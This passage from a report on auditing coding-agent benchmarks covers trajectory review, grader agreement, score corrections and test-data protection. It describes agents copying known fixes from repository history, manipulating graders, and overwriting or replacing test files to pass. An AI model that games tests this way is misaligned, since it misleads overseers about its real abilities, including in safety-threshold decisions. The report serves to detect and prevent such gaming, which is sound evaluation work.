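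The evaluator should also check that the scaffold works properly. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reports doing this by reproducing OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 in Codex. A match is good evidence that the set-up is not lowering the model's score. But if the developer's agents could look up fixes, a matching score may be inflated too.

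Next, the evaluator reads the trajectories, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. These can reveal copied fixes, attempts to manipulate the grader, and runs that failed for reasons unrelated to programming. *Reference Tables*, by the software company nilenso, shows how 730 runs per model ended on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 solved 36.3% of the tasks and a Claude 4.5 model solved 43.7%. But 107 of GPT-5's runs hit an error before the agent submitted anything, compared with 12 of Claude's.

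If only runs with a submission are counted, the scores are 42.5% and 44.4%, and the gap shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.9. This comparison may overstate GPT-5's ability, because its errors could have occurred mostly on hard tasks. Still, an evaluator should find out whether the model or the limits and software around it caused those errors before calling Claude the better programmer.

A language model can read all the trajectories, but people need to check its judgements, and a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree 90% of the time. Since each passes 90 items, however, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only:

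(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

An auditing model has missed half of the copied fixes that a human grader found. Even a careful grader will miss exploits that leave no trace and fixes that the agent remembered without saying so.

### After the grader's decision

The grader's decisions need checking in both directions. The evaluator draws a random sample of passes and looks for wrong code, then draws a random sample of failures and looks for correct code. The two results give a corrected score:

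corrected score = score × (1 − share of passes that are wrong) + (1 − score) × share of failures that are correct

Suppose an agent scores 70%, and the evaluator finds that 10 of 50 sampled passes are wrong and 5 of 50 sampled failures are correct. The corrected score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 59%. The small samples alone give it a margin of error of about eight points either way.

Automated retesting is cheap enough to run on larger samples. Based on Yao and colleagues' costs, a full audit would cost about $9 per pass, mostly for the long tasks in DeepSWE. Checking failures takes more human time, because someone has to decide whether the request justified what the test required.

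New tests can also be wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a benchmark for judging tests, with a pool of correct changes and a pool of incorrect ones for each of 619 tasks. A good test should accept all the correct changes and reject the incorrect ones. An evaluator can make a smaller version of this check by running each new test on a second valid solution as well as the gold patch. This catches tests that require a detail specific to the gold patch, but someone has to confirm that the second solution is valid.

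The published result should include a margin of error, the number of runs, the effort setting, the spending and time limits, and any tasks left out. A comparison between agents needs a paired test. This step keeps readers from making too much of small leads, and its main drawback is the extra runs. It doesn't correct systematic errors. If an agent has open access to the fixes, running it 20 times gives a very precise measurement of something other than its coding ability.

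Finally, maintainers review a sample of the passing changes blind, as in METR's study. They can find poor code that tests miss, but they cannot detect contamination, because a memorised gold patch looks like excellent work. Their time is scarce, so it makes sense to leave this step until last and use it only on changes that have passed the earlier checks.

### A worked example on SWE-bench Pro

In Cursor's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on Pro with open access and 73.0% in sealed runs. Yao and colleagues refuted 29.2% of another model's passes on the same benchmark. Applying that rate to the sealed score gives:

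73.0% × (1 − 0.292) = 51.7%

It would be easy to announce that an 87% score is "really" 52%, but the second correction comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, in a different scaffold. That model scored 51.4% before the retest, so it had many more failed attempts that weak tests could let through. The same data can be put another way: Pro's tests accepted about 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsuccessful attempts. If they accepted the same share of the sealed agent's unsuccessful attempts, and rejected no correct work, its true rate would be:

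(0.73 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.64, or about 64%

Two reasonable ways of applying the same result to Opus 4.8 therefore give estimates more than 12 points apart, and the data don't show which is closer.

The corrections may also overlap. If an agent finds the hidden tests online and writes code that satisfies only those tests, sealing would prevent the pass and a retest would refute it. Subtracting both corrections from the open score gives about 48%, but counts such passes twice. Applying the second correction to the sealed score avoids the double count, but only if the refutation rate is the same with and without look-ups. The rate could well be higher without look-ups, because a copied gold patch passes every test that the gold patch passes.

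False fails, by contrast, lower the score. The sealed agent failed 27% of the tasks, and OpenAI's reviews found that many of Pro's tests reject correct work. If a third of those failures were correct solutions, the score should be nine points higher. Lost access to documentation also lowers the sealed score, while remembered fixes raise it.

The 52% therefore illustrates how much a headline score can shrink, but it isn't an estimate of what Opus 4.8 can do. An estimate would require retesting that agent's own sealed runs. Auditing all of its roughly 534 passes at $9 each would cost about $4,800, and people would also need to check a sample of the roughly 197 failures.

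### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Developers can prevent some of these errors before anyone runs the benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, reports of earlier faults and their own experience. It covers how developers report results, along with two conditions that a score has to meet:

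- **Task validity**: an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure. A fix left in the repository's history breaks this condition, because an agent can succeed without the skill.
- **Outcome validity**: the grader records a success if, and only if, the agent completed the task. Low-coverage tests break this condition.

Running an agent that does nothing is among the easiest checks available, and it can expose a weak grader. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, but the grader checks only that the booking stayed the same. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than one built on GPT-4o.

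Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. They measured several of the effects:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Share of correct programs about 31 points too high |
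| OSWorld, using a desktop computer | Websites in the Chrome tasks changed after release | One agent's score on those tasks 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | Grader looks for a command in a log, not for its effect | Scores 32.5 points too high |

The SWE-Lancer figure shows only what an exploit could achieve. In CVE-Bench, one type of attack makes a database pause when a guess about its contents is right. The grader accepted any log entry containing the pause command, even if the command never ran. The team also used the checklist to find a server that agents could reach by a shortcut, and closing that shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

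A checklist's results depend on how well people apply it. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified all ten points for task validity, including one for keeping the answers away from the agent, but other researchers reported that agents could find the fixes in the repository history. Zhu and colleagues also marked the tasks as solvable because each came from a real issue with a real pull request, but OpenAI later found dozens that were nearly impossible. Verified got only four of 13 points for reporting, because it had no measures against contamination, no statistical significance and no human baseline.

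Benchmark developers still use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a set of machine-learning research tasks and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. Developers who assess their own benchmark have a conflict of interest, but written answers to each point at least give outsiders something to check.

### Audit trails and internal benchmarks

Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in November 2026. Whoever publishes a score should say how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should give a second score for that part.

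Most of this information already exists, so the rule would take much less work than a new audit. It would also have made OpenAI's reviews more useful. OpenAI published how many tasks in Pro it considered broken but not which ones, so nobody else can recalculate a score with those tasks removed. Wang and colleagues released their findings for each task, so others can dispute individual judgements.

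Ganhotra wants the same rule for developers' internal benchmarks. In its launch announcement for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It included no results for rival models and did not explain what the tasks were or who had checked them. Anthropic used an internal coding test to compare Claude Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor, and Cursor advertised Composer 2.5 with its own CursorBench. Outsiders cannot check any of the three companies' numbers.

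Cursor does explain where its tasks come from. It traces finished code back to the request a programmer gave an agent, so each task has a realistic request and a known solution. Many of the tasks use Cursor's own code. These sources make contamination less likely, but Cursor's explanation doesn't show whether the tests are fair or whether the requests happen to suit its scaffold.

Keeping tasks secret serves a good purpose, which publishing them all would defeat. A developer could instead publish a random sample of tasks and let an outside auditor inspect the rest in confidence. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but that is better than relying only on a company's account of its own product.

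### Protecting the answers

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that model developers can filter out any training document that contains it. This works only if developers apply the filter, and it misses text that lacks the string. The second limitation is serious for SWE-bench, because the original pull requests were on GitHub before the benchmark existed and contain no canary.

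Restricting access to test data gives stronger protection. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test data, which keeps out web crawlers that collect training text. Anyone with the password can still repost the files, and a password may not protect the tests during a run. SWE-Lancer's tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace files in it without knowing the password.

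Fully private tests are the least likely to be exposed, but outsiders can't review them, so faults like the ones researchers found in Verified could go unnoticed for years. Private benchmarks are also often small, like Specific Labs' set of ten tasks. OpenAI points to its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

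Replacing benchmark problems on a schedule limits how long any leak matters. Cursor renews its benchmark, CursorBench, every few months, but this makes scores from different periods hard to compare. CursorBench's problems have roughly doubled in size since the first version, so a newer model could score lower than an older model did on an earlier version and still be better. Each new batch of problems also needs its own check for faulty tests.

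Reporting scores on both the full set and a cleaned set shows readers how much the suspect tasks affect the score. But a developer who chooses which tasks to remove after seeing the results can pick the most flattering version. The removal rule should therefore be set in advance, preferably by someone with no model on the leaderboard. Removing tasks also widens the margin of error, by about 17% if an evaluator drops 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks.

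### Coding scores in safety decisions

Some AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework and says that coding evaluations inform its safety and deployment decisions. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Underestimating a model's ability can lead to a wrong decision, as can overestimating it. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of a set of tasks. One model truly solves 55%, but the tests reject a tenth of its correct work, so it scores 49.5% and goes without the safeguards. Another truly solves 45%, but the tests accept a tenth of its failed attempts, so it scores 50.5% and gets safeguards it does not need. Real decisions draw on several evaluations and on human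 judgement, which reduces the risk from any one score, but some risk remains if the evaluations share a flaw.

Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, but overestimates can also do harm. They can lead to unnecessary safeguards, direct research towards the wrong risks, and make a model look reliable enough for work it cannot do, such as checking security-critical code written by another model.

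The right test conditions also depend on what the score will be used to decide. Sealed runs suit a company that wants to know whether an agent can repair new bugs. But if the company wants to know how much damage an agent could do, it should usually give the agent the internet access, tools and repeated attempts that an attacker would have. An agent that breaks into websites is dangerous partly because it can find published exploits, so a sealed score would understate the risk, even though it may better measure what the model can work out for itself.
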